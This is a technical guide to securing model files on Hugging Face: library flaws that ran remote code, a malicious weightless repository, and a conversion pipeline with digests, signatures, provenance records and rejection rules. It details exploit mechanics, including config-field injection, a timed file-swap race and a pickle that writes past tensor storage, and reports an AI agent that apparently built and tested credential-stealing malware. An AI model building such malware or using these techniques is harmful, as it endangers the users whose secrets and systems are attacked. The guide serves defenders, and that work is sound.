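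Some models need custom Python code, which their authors put in the repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library and Diffusers, its library for models that generate images, video and audio, are supposed to run this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The default is `False`, but attackers could get around it in both libraries.

### A configuration field that ran code

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the Transformers flaw, CVE-2026-4372. The attack needed one extra field in `config.json`:

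1. Transformers copied nearly every field in the file onto an object in memory, including fields meant only for the library's internal use.
2. One internal field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the program that calculates attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other.
3. If the field's value had the form `owner/name`, Transformers treated it as a repository of such programs on Hugging Face. It downloaded the Python package from there and imported it, which ran the attacker's code.

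Transformers didn't check `trust_remote_code` at any of these steps. The malicious code was in a second repository, so a reviewer who searched the model's own repository for Python files would have found none. In Pluto Security's demonstration, the model then finished loading normally.

The library's developers had partly anticipated the problem. Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration. When it read one, it overrode the public version of the same setting but did not remove the internal field.

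The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on computers with the optional `kernels` package installed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 and doesn't mention the package. Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to a change that first appeared in 4.56.0, so Pluto's narrower range is probably right.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions in the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`. The smaller figure is the better guide to exposure, though neither is a count of people. Pluto Security argues that the condition concentrated the risk on valuable GPU servers instead of reducing it, but it probably did both. The post describes a demonstration and reports no real attack using the flaw.

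Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, less than two weeks after the report. The public vulnerability record followed 81 days later, and until then the only notice was a line about kernels in the release notes. An operator who updates only after advisories would have stayed exposed for most of that time.

Version 5.3.0 ignores two internal fields when it reads a configuration, and it requires `trust_remote_code=True` for attention programs from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers think of every dangerous name. A related flaw supports this view. According to Averlon's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-5241*, the configuration of LightGlue, an image-matching model, could set `trust_remote_code` itself and override the user's refusal.

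### A check and a load at different moments

The Diffusers flaws had a different cause. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code while downloading a model, then decided separately which code to load. An attacker could exploit any difference between the check and the later decision.

The `model_index.json` that Diffusers checked could differ from the one it loaded simply because it fetched them at different times. Diffusers first requested this file, which lists a model's parts, and checked it for custom code. It then requested the whole repository. Unless the user had specified a version, each request fetched the newest one. An attacker could publish a harmless file, wait for the check, and replace the file before the second request. Diffusers would then read the new `model_index.json`, find a reference to custom code, and run that code.

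Zaban and Shani measured the gap between the requests as about 0.3 seconds. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), the advisory for this variant, gives about 0.5 seconds. An attacker could not reliably hit this gap for one chosen victim, but an attacker with a popular model could switch the files back and forth and catch some downloads by chance. If the model had a million first-time downloads a month, spread evenly, about 0.39 would start each second, and on average about 0.12 would be inside a 0.3-second gap at any instant. The attacker would then catch roughly one victim for every nine switches.

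Diffusers 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, fixed this variant and four others:

| Record | Why the check missed the code | Would fixing the version have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository changed between the two requests | Yes |
| CVE-2026-44827 | With no custom code requested, the loader looked for a file called `None.py` and ran it; the check ignored that name | No |
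| CVE-2026-44513, first variant | The user named a second repository for the code, but the check searched the model's repository | No |
| CVE-2026-44513, second variant | The model was in a local folder and the code in a repository; the check ran only for downloaded models | No |
| CVE-2026-44513, third variant | The model and its code were both in a local folder | No |

The last row matters to anyone who follows the usual advice to download a model once and keep a copy. This closes the timing gap, but before version 0.38.0 it also skipped the check. As a temporary measure, OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) advises users to search the folder for unexpected `.py` files before loading it. The fix moves the check to the function that loads the code, so every route passes through it.

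Zaban and Shani found a similar timing flaw in Transformers, which affects users who have agreed to run a repository's code. In some cases the library could fetch code newer than the configuration it had just read. It printed a warning but ran the code anyway.

### A malicious model with no weights

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported an attack in which the companion files were the entire payload. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an account published a fake Llama model that contained malicious pickles and a program for stealing credentials. Five hours later, the account published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights.

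In the second repository, a `config.json` field called `auto_map` pointed Transformers to Python classes that the attacker had written. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True` ran the attacker's code before the library looked for any weights. The repository contained no pickle for Hugging Face's scanner to find, and the site showed no warning.

The code collected access tokens and other secrets, then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A firewall that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would have let this upload through. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it.

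JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and tested the models, and that the agent had leaked its own keys in its first test. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. Unlike the two library flaws, this attack needed the user's permission, which many users give because some legitimate models won't load without it.

Users can also run a companion file directly. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release with an added `loader.py`, which installed a program that steals data from Windows computers. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it. A service that converted the repository's weights and copied its other files would have republished the malware.

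### Which companion files to rebuild, copy or drop

A converter can treat each companion file in one of three ways:

| File | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json`, `generation_config.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | Rebuild from a list of permitted fields | Fields can select code |
| `model_index.json` in Diffusers | Rebuild, with class names from a reviewed list | The file decides which classes the library loads |
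| Index of a model split into shards | Rebuild from the checked headers | The original can contain unsafe paths |
| Chat template | Replace with a reviewed copy | It can add instructions to a conversation |
| Tokenizer vocabulary and rules | Copy after validation | The model needs exactly these entries |
| Licence | Copy as plain text | Later users need its terms |
| README | Write a new one that names the source | The original can tell users to run commands |
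| Python files, scripts, notebooks, compiled programs | Drop | They can run code |
| Optimizer state, training settings, the original pickle | Drop from the release | Users don't need them to run the model |

Rebuilding a config file means reading the original as ordinary JSON, checking each permitted value's type and range, and writing only those values to a new file. This removes `_attn_implementation_internal` and `auto_map` even if nobody knows they are dangerous.

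Pluto Security also suggests rejecting configurations with unexpected fields that begin with an underscore. This check can help flag suspicious files, but it is a poor way to decide which files to accept. It would miss `auto_map`, which doesn't begin with an underscore, and legitimate Diffusers files contain fields that do, such as `_class_name`. The type of a field's value can matter as much as the field's name. In the timing attack, the value of `_class_name` changed from a string to a list that referred to the attacker's file.

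The list of permitted fields must include everything that affects the model's calculations. If a rebuilt Llama configuration omitted `rms_norm_eps`, a small number used in normalization, Transformers would use its default. The tensors would still have the right shapes and the model would load, but its answers could be slightly worse. An unfamiliar field should therefore stop the job until someone decides whether the model needs it. Fields that only record a library version can go on a second list of fields to discard.

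Tokenizers are harder to validate because a harmful change can look ordinary. If someone swapped the vocabulary entries for "allow" and "deny", the file would still be valid and every weight would be correct, but the model's answers would show the wrong word. A size limit and a strict JSON parser protect the program that reads the file, and the operator can check the content by comparing it with the original developer's copy. If the uploader claims to have changed the vocabulary, a person has to review the difference.

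Some architectures need custom code. An operator who wants to publish such a model has to review the code and maintain it as software, separately from the conversion.

### Fixing the version and the bytes

The Diffusers timing flaw existed because two steps of one process fetched the same thing separately. A conversion service can easily repeat this mistake by having its scanner, converter and second reader each download the model by name, which lets an attacker give each of them a different file.

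To prevent this, the fetcher asks for the repository's current commit ID, a 40-character code that identifies one exact version, and uses it in every later request. A branch name such as `main` refers to whatever is newest, and a repository's owner can also move a tag to another version. With Hugging Face's Python library, the fetcher can obtain the ID and the list of files in one response, without loading anything:

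```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

info = HfApi().model_info("author/model", files_metadata=True)
print(info.sha)                                   # the commit ID
for f in info.siblings:
    print(f.rfilename, f.size, f.lfs.sha256 if f.lfs else None)
```

The fetcher then downloads each file it needs once, computes its SHA-256 digest and stores it read-only. The scanner, the converter and the second reader receive those stored bytes and never contact the source site. The service should keep the original after the job, because an attacker can delete a malicious version from the repository's history. Zaban and Shani expect such a deletion in a timing attack, where the owner would restore the harmless version within seconds.

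### What Hugging Face's stored hashes establish

The last column printed by the code above is a digest that Hugging Face stores. For each large file, the repository contains a small pointer with the file's SHA-256 digest and size, and the site stores the file elsewhere. If the fetcher computes the same digest from its download, it has received the bytes that belong to that commit. This check detects damaged or incomplete downloads and files altered by a mirror or cache.

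Small files such as `config.json` usually have no stored SHA-256 digest. Git, the version-control system behind the repository, instead identifies each one by a SHA-1 hash of a short prefix followed by the file's contents, so the identifier won't match an ordinary digest of the same file. Researchers have also constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the fetcher should record its own SHA-256 digest for every file.

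A matching hash doesn't show that the file is safe, that its author is honest, or that the weights are the ones the original developer released. The malicious pickle in JFrog's case had a correct hash. The hash comes from the same site as the file, so anyone who takes over the uploader's account can publish a new file, and the site will compute a correct hash for it.

Someone who controlled Hugging Face's storage and database might be able to replace both a file and its digest. In July 2026 intruders reached several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, but Zaban and Shani report that the company found no evidence of changes to public models. A digest that the operator saved earlier on a separate system, or that the developer published elsewhere, would reveal a later replacement.

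### Three different digests

A conversion needs digests of three different things:

| Digest of | What it covers | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| The source file | Every byte of the download | Two steps, or two people, used the same source |
| The output file | Every byte of the converted file | A user has the file that the verifier approved |
| One tensor | Its name, dtype, shape and values | Two files contain the same tensor |

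The source and output digests won't match, even after a perfect conversion, because each covers its own format's bytes, such as the pickle or the safetensors header, as well as the tensor data. Two correct safetensors conversions of the same model can also have different digests, because one program may write the tensors in a different order or add metadata.

Comparing the models therefore requires a digest for each tensor, computed in a way that doesn't depend on the file format. Both programs have to feed exactly the same bytes to SHA-256:

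```python
import hashlib, json

def tensor_digest(name, dtype, shape, data):
    # data: values in row order, little-endian, with no gaps
    label = json.dumps([name, dtype, list(shape)]).encode("ascii")
    h = hashlib.sha256(len(label).to_bytes(8, "little"))
    h.update(label)
    h.update(data)
    return h.hexdigest()

def differences(source, output):        # each maps names to digests
    return {name for name in source.keys() | output.keys()
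            if source.get(name) != output.get(name)}
```

The label has to include the shape because tensors of shape [2, 3] and [3, 2] can have identical bytes. It includes the dtype because the same bytes represent different values in F16 and BF16, two 16-bit number formats. The brackets and quotation marks separate the fields. If the program joined the name and shape without them, the labels for a tensor called `a` with 12 elements and one called `a1` with 2 would both begin with `a12`.

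### One altered value

Take the safetensors file from the earlier example, with the tensors `embed.weight` and `norm.weight`. The source's `norm.weight` contains the numbers 1.0 and 0.5. Suppose that a malicious pickle takes over the converter and changes 0.5 to 0.75 before the converter writes the file:

| Read from | Values of `norm.weight` | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| The source, by the second reader | 1.0, 0.5 | `00 00 80 3f 00 00 00 3f` |
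| The output, by the verifier | 1.0, 0.75 | `00 00 80 3f 00 00 40 3f` |

The altered output differs from an unaltered one only at byte 174. It has the same length, 176 bytes, and the same header. It passes every format check, and its names and shapes match the schema.

For each version of `norm.weight`, the function hashes 43 bytes: 8 for the label's length, 27 for the label, and 8 for the values. The single changed byte produces an unrelated digest, so `differences` returns `norm.weight`. The digests of `embed.weight` still match, so the operator knows to inspect `norm.weight`.

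The comparison works only because the converter computed neither digest. If it had computed either one, the attacker's code could have altered the tensor's value before the converter hashed it, and the digest would have matched the altered tensor.

### Comparing two converters

The second reader can also be a full converter. An operator might run a parsing converter in one container and a restricted PyTorch loader in another, give both the same source bytes, and have the verifier compute tensor digests from the two outputs. The verifier should ignore whole-file digests, which can differ for harmless reasons.

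The programs have to agree beforehand on the names for tied weights, the rule for removing prefixes, and the precision. They should hash the stored bytes instead of decoded numbers, because decoding can change the bits of a NaN and can hide the difference between zero and negative zero, which compare as equal but have different bytes.

A mismatch shows that at least one output is wrong but not which one. The pattern of mismatches often helps to identify the cause. If every mismatched tensor starts partway through a shared storage, a bug like the offset error in candle_core is likely. If a single tensor differs in a file whose pickle also calls `exec`, tampering is more plausible. The service shouldn't publish either output until someone has found the cause, and a third program can help to find it.

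A match is weaker evidence if the converters share code, as the three Rust readers share an archive library. Comparing two copies of the same converter would detect only random errors, because if one copy misread a malicious file, the other would misread it in the same way.

### Signing a manifest

Digests help later users only if those users can trust the list of digests. An attacker who replaces a model can also replace a text file of digests next to it. A digital signature lets users detect this. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the list hasn't changed since.

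*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard way of signing a model's files together. The signing program computes a digest of each file in the model's folder, lists the file names and digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest rather than each file. The manifest can cover the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights. If it does, replacing the configuration with one from another signed model would make verification fail.

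The result is a detached signature, a separate file that doesn't alter the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this file contains both the manifest and the signature, so publishers don't have to distribute them separately.

A publisher can sign with an ordinary key, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate that is valid for a short time and links the signature to an account, such as an email address. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. To verify a model, a user's program does three things:

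1. It checks the signature on the manifest.
2. It checks that the signer is the one the user expected.
3. It computes the digest of every file and compares it with the manifest.

The user has to supply the signer's expected identity. Otherwise an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement under another name, and the signature would still be valid.

IBM's *Signature verification* shows how this works for its Granite language models. The user downloads the complete repository and makes sure that nobody has added, removed or changed a file. The user then runs a verification command that specifies IBM's signing address and identity provider. The command excludes two items that belong to Git, and verification does not cover any files the user excludes. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that changes may break existing uses.

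Adoption is limited. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA signs all its own models in its NGC Catalog and that Google has been working on a prototype. NVIDIA, Google and IBM all contributed to the specification, so their use of it doesn't show wider demand. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool from the Sigstore developers for checking signed models in Kubernetes, a common system for running containers.

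### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that they are harmless. The account in JFrog's report could have signed its malicious repository, and verification would have correctly confirmed that the files came from that account. A trusted company's signature also doesn't rule out a backdoor in its training data or an attack on its systems before signing.

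OpenSSF proposes that model sites sign each upload automatically and display a "signed" status. This would protect users against later changes to the files, but the status would be reliable only if the uploader's account was secure. If someone had stolen SFconvertbot's token in 2024, such a site would have signed the forged conversions too.

Conversion also changes the file's digest, so the original developer's signature, which covers the digest of the pickle file, can't verify the safetensors file. The conversion service has to sign the new file, and a user who trusts the developer then has to decide whether to trust the service as well. The service's signature alone isn't enough to make that decision.

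### Linking the source to the output

The service can provide that information in a provenance record, a signed statement of how it made the file. SLSA's *Dependency Provenance*, a draft from a project that sets security standards for software supply chains, offers a useful pattern. When an organisation brings in software from outside, the record identifies the original, the system that admitted it and the results of the checks. A shortened record for a conversion could look like this:

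```json
{
  "output": {"file": "model.safetensors", "sha256": "..."},
  "source": {
    "repository": "author/model",
    "commit": "...",
    "file": "pytorch_model.bin",
    "sha256": "..."
  },
  "converter": {"name": "pt-loader", "version": "0.1.3", "image": "sha256:..."},
  "second_reader": {"name": "...", "version": "...", "image": "sha256:..."},
  "verifier": {"version": "...", "schema": "gpt2-3"},
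  "tensors": {"file": "tensors.json", "sha256": "..."},
  "precision_changed": false,
  "companions": {"rebuilt": ["config.json"], "dropped": ["loader.py"]}
}
```

The file `tensors.json` lists every tensor's digest. The program that starts the containers fills in the converter's version and image digest, since a compromised converter could report any version. After the verifier approves the output, the publisher signs the record with a key that the other roles can't access.

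Anyone who has the source can then check the conversion without trusting the service, by repeating it with a different program and comparing the tensor digests. If the author has deleted the source, the record preserves its digest but not its contents, which is another reason for the service to keep a copy.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends letting each user decide which signed claims to trust. One organisation might accept any conversion with a valid record, while another might require two named converters to agree. If researchers later find that one version of a converter reads some tensors from the wrong position, users can search their records for that version's image digest and replace only the affected models.

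## One checkpoint from receipt to release, and the grounds for rejection

The order of the stages matters because some later programs are safe only for files that have passed the earlier checks. The example below follows one checkpoint through every stage. The checkpoint, its author and its repository, `example-lab/harbour`, are invented.

The file is called `pytorch_model.bin` and holds a small language model. Its author saved it during training, so it also contains the state of Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight:

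| Tensor | Shape | Strides | Bytes of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `embed.weight` | [30000, 768] | [768, 1] | 92,160,000 |
| `lm_head.weight` | [30000, 768] | [768, 1] | None of its own; shares the storage of `embed.weight` |
| `norm.weight` | [768] | [1] | 3,072 |
| `proj.weight` | [768, 768] | [1, 768] | 2,359,296 |
| Six optimizer tensors | As above | As above | 189,044,736 |

Every value is a four-byte F32, so the embedding's 30,000 × 768 = 23,040,000 values must occupy exactly 92,160,000 bytes. The three storages that hold the model add up to 94,522,368 bytes, a third of the total.

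### From download to release

**The operator looks for an existing safetensors file.** If the publisher has released one, it can go straight to the verifier and nobody needs to open the pickle. The operator should check who added the file, since one from a conversion bot's pull request was not converted by the publisher. The `harbour` repository has only the pickle.

**Fetch and hash.** The fetcher records the commit ID, downloads the file once and checks its SHA-256 digest against the one Hugging Face stores. It also saves the site's scan result, because Hugging Face marks suspicious files "unsafe" but still lets users download them, as *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025) points out.

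An isolated job identifies the container from the file's opening bytes and archive index, ignoring the `.bin` extension. It finds a ZIP archive with one `data.pkl`, a version number and nine storages. PyTorch pads its archives so that each entry's data starts at a multiple of 64 bytes, so the job accepts the small gaps this creates.

**Scan.** The scanner finds only callables from PyTorch's weights-only list.

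The second reader independently lists the source file's tensors without running the pickle, computes their digests and checks their bounds. The embedding's last value is at position 23,039,999 of a storage with 23,040,000 elements, so it fits. The reader also finds that `lm_head.weight` and `embed.weight` refer to exactly the same bytes.

**The operator first tries a parsing converter, pt-loader.** According to its installation notes, the Python package is named `pt-safe-loader` but imported as `pt_loader`. Someone who guesses the name when building the converter's image could install a different package. With its default settings, pt-loader stops at `proj.weight` because the tensor's values aren't in row order.

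**Fall back to weights-only loading.** A fresh isolated container runs a restricted PyTorch loader, takes out the state dict and writes the three tensors that the schema calls for:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

KEEP = ["embed.weight", "norm.weight", "proj.weight"]

data = torch.load("/in/model.bin", map_location="cpu",
                  weights_only=True, mmap=True)
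weights = data["model"]
save_file({name: weights[name].clone(memory_format=torch.contiguous_format)
           for name in KEEP}, "/out/model.safetensors")
```

With `mmap=True`, PyTorch reads storages from disk as the program needs them, so the unused optimizer state takes up little memory.

**Verify and compare.** The host removes the container and copies out the file. The header's JSON has 242 characters, padded to 248, so the file must be 8 + 248 + 94,522,368 = 94,522,624 bytes long. The verifier confirms the length, checks the names and shapes against the schema, and finds that the three tensor digests match the second reader's list.

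**Signing, release and cleanup.** The publisher signs a manifest covering the weights and the rebuilt companion files, in the format Maruseac and colleagues describe, and uploads all of them. It then downloads the released copy and checks its digest to detect a damaged upload. The service destroys the virtual machine that ran the conversion, as it also does after a failure, and keeps the original pickle in storage that no model loader can reach.

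### The controlling program

A small program starts each stage and decides what happens next. It never parses the model itself. In outline:

```python
def process(repository, commit):
    result = REJECT
    try:
        source = fetch(repository, commit)
        identify(source)
        scan(source)
        expected = second_reader(source)     # includes the bounds tests
        output = parsing_converter(source)
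        if output.problem in UNSUPPORTED:    # a short list of fixed codes
            output = weights_only_converter(source)
        copy = copy_out(output)
        verify(copy, schema_for(source))
        compare(copy, expected)
        result = RELEASE
    except Finding as finding:               # a check failed
        result = GROUNDS.get(finding.code, REJECT)
    except Exception:                        # anything unforeseen
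        result = REJECT
    finally:
        destroy_workers()

    if result == RELEASE:
        publish(sign(copy))
    record(repository, commit, result)
```

The result starts as `REJECT`, and only one line, after all the checks, changes it to `RELEASE`. If a stage crashes or returns an unexpected code, the file stays unreleased.

The fallback to PyTorch needs the most care, because using it after every parser error would give the most suspicious files to the loader with more known flaws. `UNSUPPORTED` therefore lists only harmless limitations, such as a non-contiguous tensor. The second reader also runs before PyTorch, so PyTorch never opens a file whose declared sizes are false.

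In *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, ez-lbz (2026) reports an unsafe fallback in `torch.export.load`, the PyTorch function that opens exported models saved as `.pt2` files. If the restricted load raises an error, or if the file's own settings specify pickle, the function loads the weights with Python's full unpickler. The report is a user's submission to a vulnerability database, with a proposed fix, and not an advisory from PyTorch. Until the question is settled, a service should treat `.pt2` as an unsupported container.

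### Checkpoints that need extra handling

**Tensors that share storage.** Safetensors can't record that two names refer to the same data. Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* explains that some frameworks don't support sharing and that it would complicate loading one tensor at a time. The library's `save_model` function keeps the first name that covers the whole storage and drops the others. The matching `load_model` accepts the missing names, but an ordinary load reports them as errors.

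Different tools may keep different names. According to a copy of its documentation at GeneNetwork, another Hugging Face saving function drops the name that comes first alphabetically. If both descriptions are accurate, one function would keep `embed.weight` and the other `lm_head.weight`. The operator's schema should therefore specify which name to keep. The rebuilt configuration must also preserve the setting that ties the two tensors together, or the model library may fill the missing tensor with random numbers.

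If two tensors cover different parts of a storage and neither covers all of it, the converter can write each as a separate copy. This uses more space if they overlap but doesn't change the values.

**Non-contiguous tensors.** Safetensors does not store strides. It requires values to be packed in row order, and `save_model` rearranges them by default, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*. A program that calls `save_file` has to rearrange them itself.

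The `clone` call in the example makes a separate copy of the tensor and puts its values in row order. Plain `clone()` also makes a separate copy, but it normally preserves a transposed matrix's strides. `contiguous()` puts the values in row order, but if they are already in order, it returns the original tensor, still attached to its shared storage.

The converter has to find the model's state dict among other contents such as optimizer state, usually under a key such as `model` or `state_dict`. The operator can keep a short list of accepted keys and quarantine any file with more than one match. Some training programs save both the latest weights and a running average, often called `ema`, and a person has to decide which users should get.

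The operator can call `torch.load` inside `FakeTensorMode` to get each tensor's name, shape, strides and position in the file without loading its values or reserving memory for them. The call still runs the restricted unpickler, so it belongs in the isolated container.

**Sharded files.** The fetcher downloads every shard from the same commit, and the service converts each in its own container. It releases nothing until every shard passes and the schema check covers the complete set. Tensors in different pickles can't share a storage, so a tied pair split across shards will appear as two full copies. The operator can drop one after confirming that the values match.

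GeneNetwork's saving code writes 5 GB shards, which exceed pt-loader's default archive limit of 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB).

**Quantized and custom tensor classes.** One version of the Safetensors library lists 15 element types, including two 8-bit floating-point types. None corresponds to PyTorch's quantized tensors, which store small integers with the scales needed to convert them back to ordinary numbers. A converter can write the integers and scales as separate tensors. With one-byte integers and one F32 scale per row, the example's embedding would need 23,040,000 + 120,000 = 23,160,000 bytes. The loading program must know how to recombine the integers and scales, so this output needs its own schema.

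According to PyTorch, checkpoints with tensor subclasses will probably need additions to the permitted list. Asking the publisher for ordinary weights is usually easier.

**Whole pickled models.** If the file holds a model object instead of a state dict, a parsing converter can often rebuild the tensor names. PyTorch models keep their weights in a dictionary called `_parameters`, other saved tensors in `_buffers` and their component layers in `_modules`. In an example model from PyTorch's documentation, a parser can follow `_modules` to the layer `l0` and then `_parameters` to `weight`, and write the tensor as `l0.weight`, the name PyTorch would give it in a state dict. The parser also has to skip buffers marked as temporary.

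Some classes change these names with their own code, which the parser doesn't run. The schema check will catch most such cases. If parsing fails, the operator can ask the publisher to save a state dict. If that isn't possible, the service rejects the file instead of trying to load it with `weights_only=False`.

### Grounds for rejection

In the table, *reject* ends the job. *Quarantine* also keeps the file for a person to examine. *Retry* repeats a step once.

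| Ground | Stage | Evidence | Action | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digest mismatch | Fetch | The download's digest differs from the site's | Retry, then quarantine | Damaged download; suspicious if it happens again |
| Unknown container | Identify | The content matches no supported format, or matches two | Reject; quarantine if it matches two | Incompatibility; two formats suggest malice |
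| Path escaping the archive | Identify | An entry name contains `..` or starts with a slash | Quarantine | Malice |
| Failed scan | Scan | The scanner returns an error or no result | Quarantine | Either |
| Dangerous callable | Scan or second reader | The pickle calls `os.system`, `exec` or similar | Quarantine and report to the hosting site | Malice |
| Other unlisted callable | Scan, second reader or restricted loader | The callable's name and arguments | Quarantine | Incompatibility |
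| Tensor outside its storage | Second reader | The declared and actual sizes | Quarantine | Malice, or a badly made file |
| Exceeded limits | Any | The size, time or memory used | Reject; quarantine if a small file expanded | Large model; rapid expansion suggests malice |
| Converter crash | Either converter | The exit status and the last completed step | Quarantine | Either |
| Attempted network access | Either converter | A logged connection attempt | Quarantine, and replace the host | Malice |
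| Bytes not accounted for, in the source | Identify or second reader | Data outside the archive, or a storage that no tensor uses | Quarantine | Either |
| Bytes not accounted for, in the output | Verify | A gap, overlap or trailing data | Quarantine | Converter bug or compromise |
| Schema mismatch | Verify | The missing, extra or misshapen tensors | Reject | Incompatibility |
| Non-finite values | Verify and compare | Counts of NaN and infinity in source and output | Reject if the counts differ; otherwise quarantine unless the schema expects them | Lost precision or failed training |
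| Disagreement between converters | Compare | The names of the tensors that differ | Quarantine | Bug; malice if the pickle also looks suspicious |

An attempted network connection is the most serious ground for rejection in the table. A converter that only loads tensors and writes a file doesn't need the network, so an attempt probably means that code from the model ran and the loader failed to stop it. A container without a network blocks the connection but doesn't report it, so the operator also needs to log the relevant system calls. The operator should first run harmless files to check that the converter's own libraries don't attempt connections.

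Most other failures will come from non-malicious files. For example, PyTorch has a setting that leaves out the archive's checksums to save time, and an ordinary ZIP reader may report a file saved this way as damaged.

The table allows a retry only for downloads. Attacks that corrupt memory often work only some of the time and crash the program otherwise, so each automatic retry gives the attacker another attempt. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

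Each stage should report its findings as fixed codes, because free text from a program that has parsed a hostile file may itself be hostile. The safetensors reader in OCaml's *package nx* has separate errors for an invalid offset, an overflow in a size calculation, and a file that its header doesn't fully cover. Codes this specific let the controlling program look up the right action.

### A file that fails

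Suppose the same account later uploads `harbour-v2`, with the same tensor names and shapes. Its digest matches the site's, and it is a normal ZIP archive. Every callable is on PyTorch's list, so a name-based scanner finds nothing.

The second reader then finds that the embedding's storage has only 46,080,000 bytes, half of what the embedding needs. That is room for 11,520,000 F32 values, but the tensor's last value would be at position 23,039,999. The controlling program therefore quarantines the file on the ground "tensor outside its storage", and neither converter opens it.

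A reviewer might first suspect that the author reduced the numbers to 16-bit precision and forgot to update the pickle, which would explain why the size is half what was expected. An interrupted upload is unlikely, because a ZIP archive's index is at the end of the file and this file's index is intact.

The opcode listing shows that it was deliberate. After building the embedding, the pickle uses SETITEM to assign new values to row 20,000. An ordinary state dict uses that opcode to fill dictionaries and never writes into a tensor. Row 20,000 starts at position 15,360,000, 3,840,000 values past the end of the storage. OSV gives a false storage size and a misused SETITEM as the two causes of the 2026 memory flaw in weights-only mode. A PyTorch version before 2.10.0 might have written the attacker's numbers into unrelated memory.

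The reviewer rejects the file, reports it to the hosting site and looks again at the original `harbour` model, in case the same author put a backdoor in its weights.

### Who may grant an exception

The person who wants the model shouldn't approve exceptions for it. One reviewer who doesn't depend on the result can decide on an unusual size limit or an extra tensor. Permitting a callable should have two reviewers, at least one of whom can read the library's source code.

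An exception should apply to one source digest and one ground for rejection, and should include the reason, the reviewers' names and an expiry date. If the author uploads a new version, it will have a different digest and the exception won't apply. The publisher can include the exception in the signed provenance record so users can decide whether to accept it.

Some findings should allow no exceptions. An attempted connection, unexplained bytes in the output or mismatched results from different converters means part of the procedure may have failed. The operator has to find the cause and run the conversion again from the start.

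Exceptions do the most damage when they add to the permitted list. A callable added so that one file can load is also available to every later attacker. The risk grows faster than the list, because a pickle can pass one function's result to another. A list of 20 functions allows 400 ordered pairs of calls, counting a function followed by itself. Adding one more function raises that to 441, so a reviewer who examines only the new function misses 41 new pairs.

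Wildcards are worse because they permit every function in a library. In its notes on pickle scanning, Hugging Face suggested a permitted list that could include entries such as `numpy.*`. Most of NumPy is harmless, but its testing module has a function called `runstring`, which runs text as Python code. A loader that permits `numpy.*` would therefore let a file run almost any code.

After enough such additions, the restricted loader accepts nearly every file and no longer protects the converter. If many legitimate files need the same callable, it is safer to add code to the parser that interprets the callable's data. For example, the parser can skip an `argparse.Namespace` without creating the object, because the converter will discard its contents.

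### How official guidance compares

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance recommends formats that can't run code, weights-only loading, checksums and signatures, and a registry of model versions an organisation has tested and approved. It warns that a checksum can't reveal changes made before publication.

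The guidance says that safer formats and loading methods "rarely have significant downsides". That is reasonable advice for someone choosing between published formats, but too optimistic for someone who has only a pickle file. The passage doesn't explain how to convert one. It also recommends weights-only loading without mentioning the mode's flaws, although the second flaw became public five weeks before the update.

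The agencies describe a quarantine procedure for training data in which an organization stores outside data on dedicated isolated systems, tests it, and moves it only after it passes. They don't repeat this in their advice on model formats, though a model file that can run code needs isolation at least as much as a dataset does.

OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025) covers building and running a model from start to finish. It recommends isolated build environments, integrity checks whenever a model moves between systems, and signature verification. It also warns about code that fetches a model's latest commit after an attacker has taken over the account. Its table of tools includes ModelScan for scanning and Sigstore for signing, but no converter.

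OpenSSF acknowledges that planning may leave out integrity checks on third-party models, and that ordinary code scanners may not flag an insecure way of saving a model.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists supply chain attacks as one of ten main risks to machine learning. OpenSSF maps that risk to eight of the nine stages it defines in the development process. The *Secure AI/ML Model Ops Cheat Sheet*, Y-Security's copy of OWASP's guidance on running models, covers much more than file conversion, and its list of threats begins with poisoned training data.

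PyTorch's security policy, in the copy at Debian's *SECURITY.md*, is the closest advice to the procedure here. It recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox and describes safetensors as the safest format but the most restricted in what it supports. An organisation still has to decide what to do when a model doesn't fit those restrictions. The registry that the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends would be a good place to record those decisions, with the digests and exceptions for each approved model.
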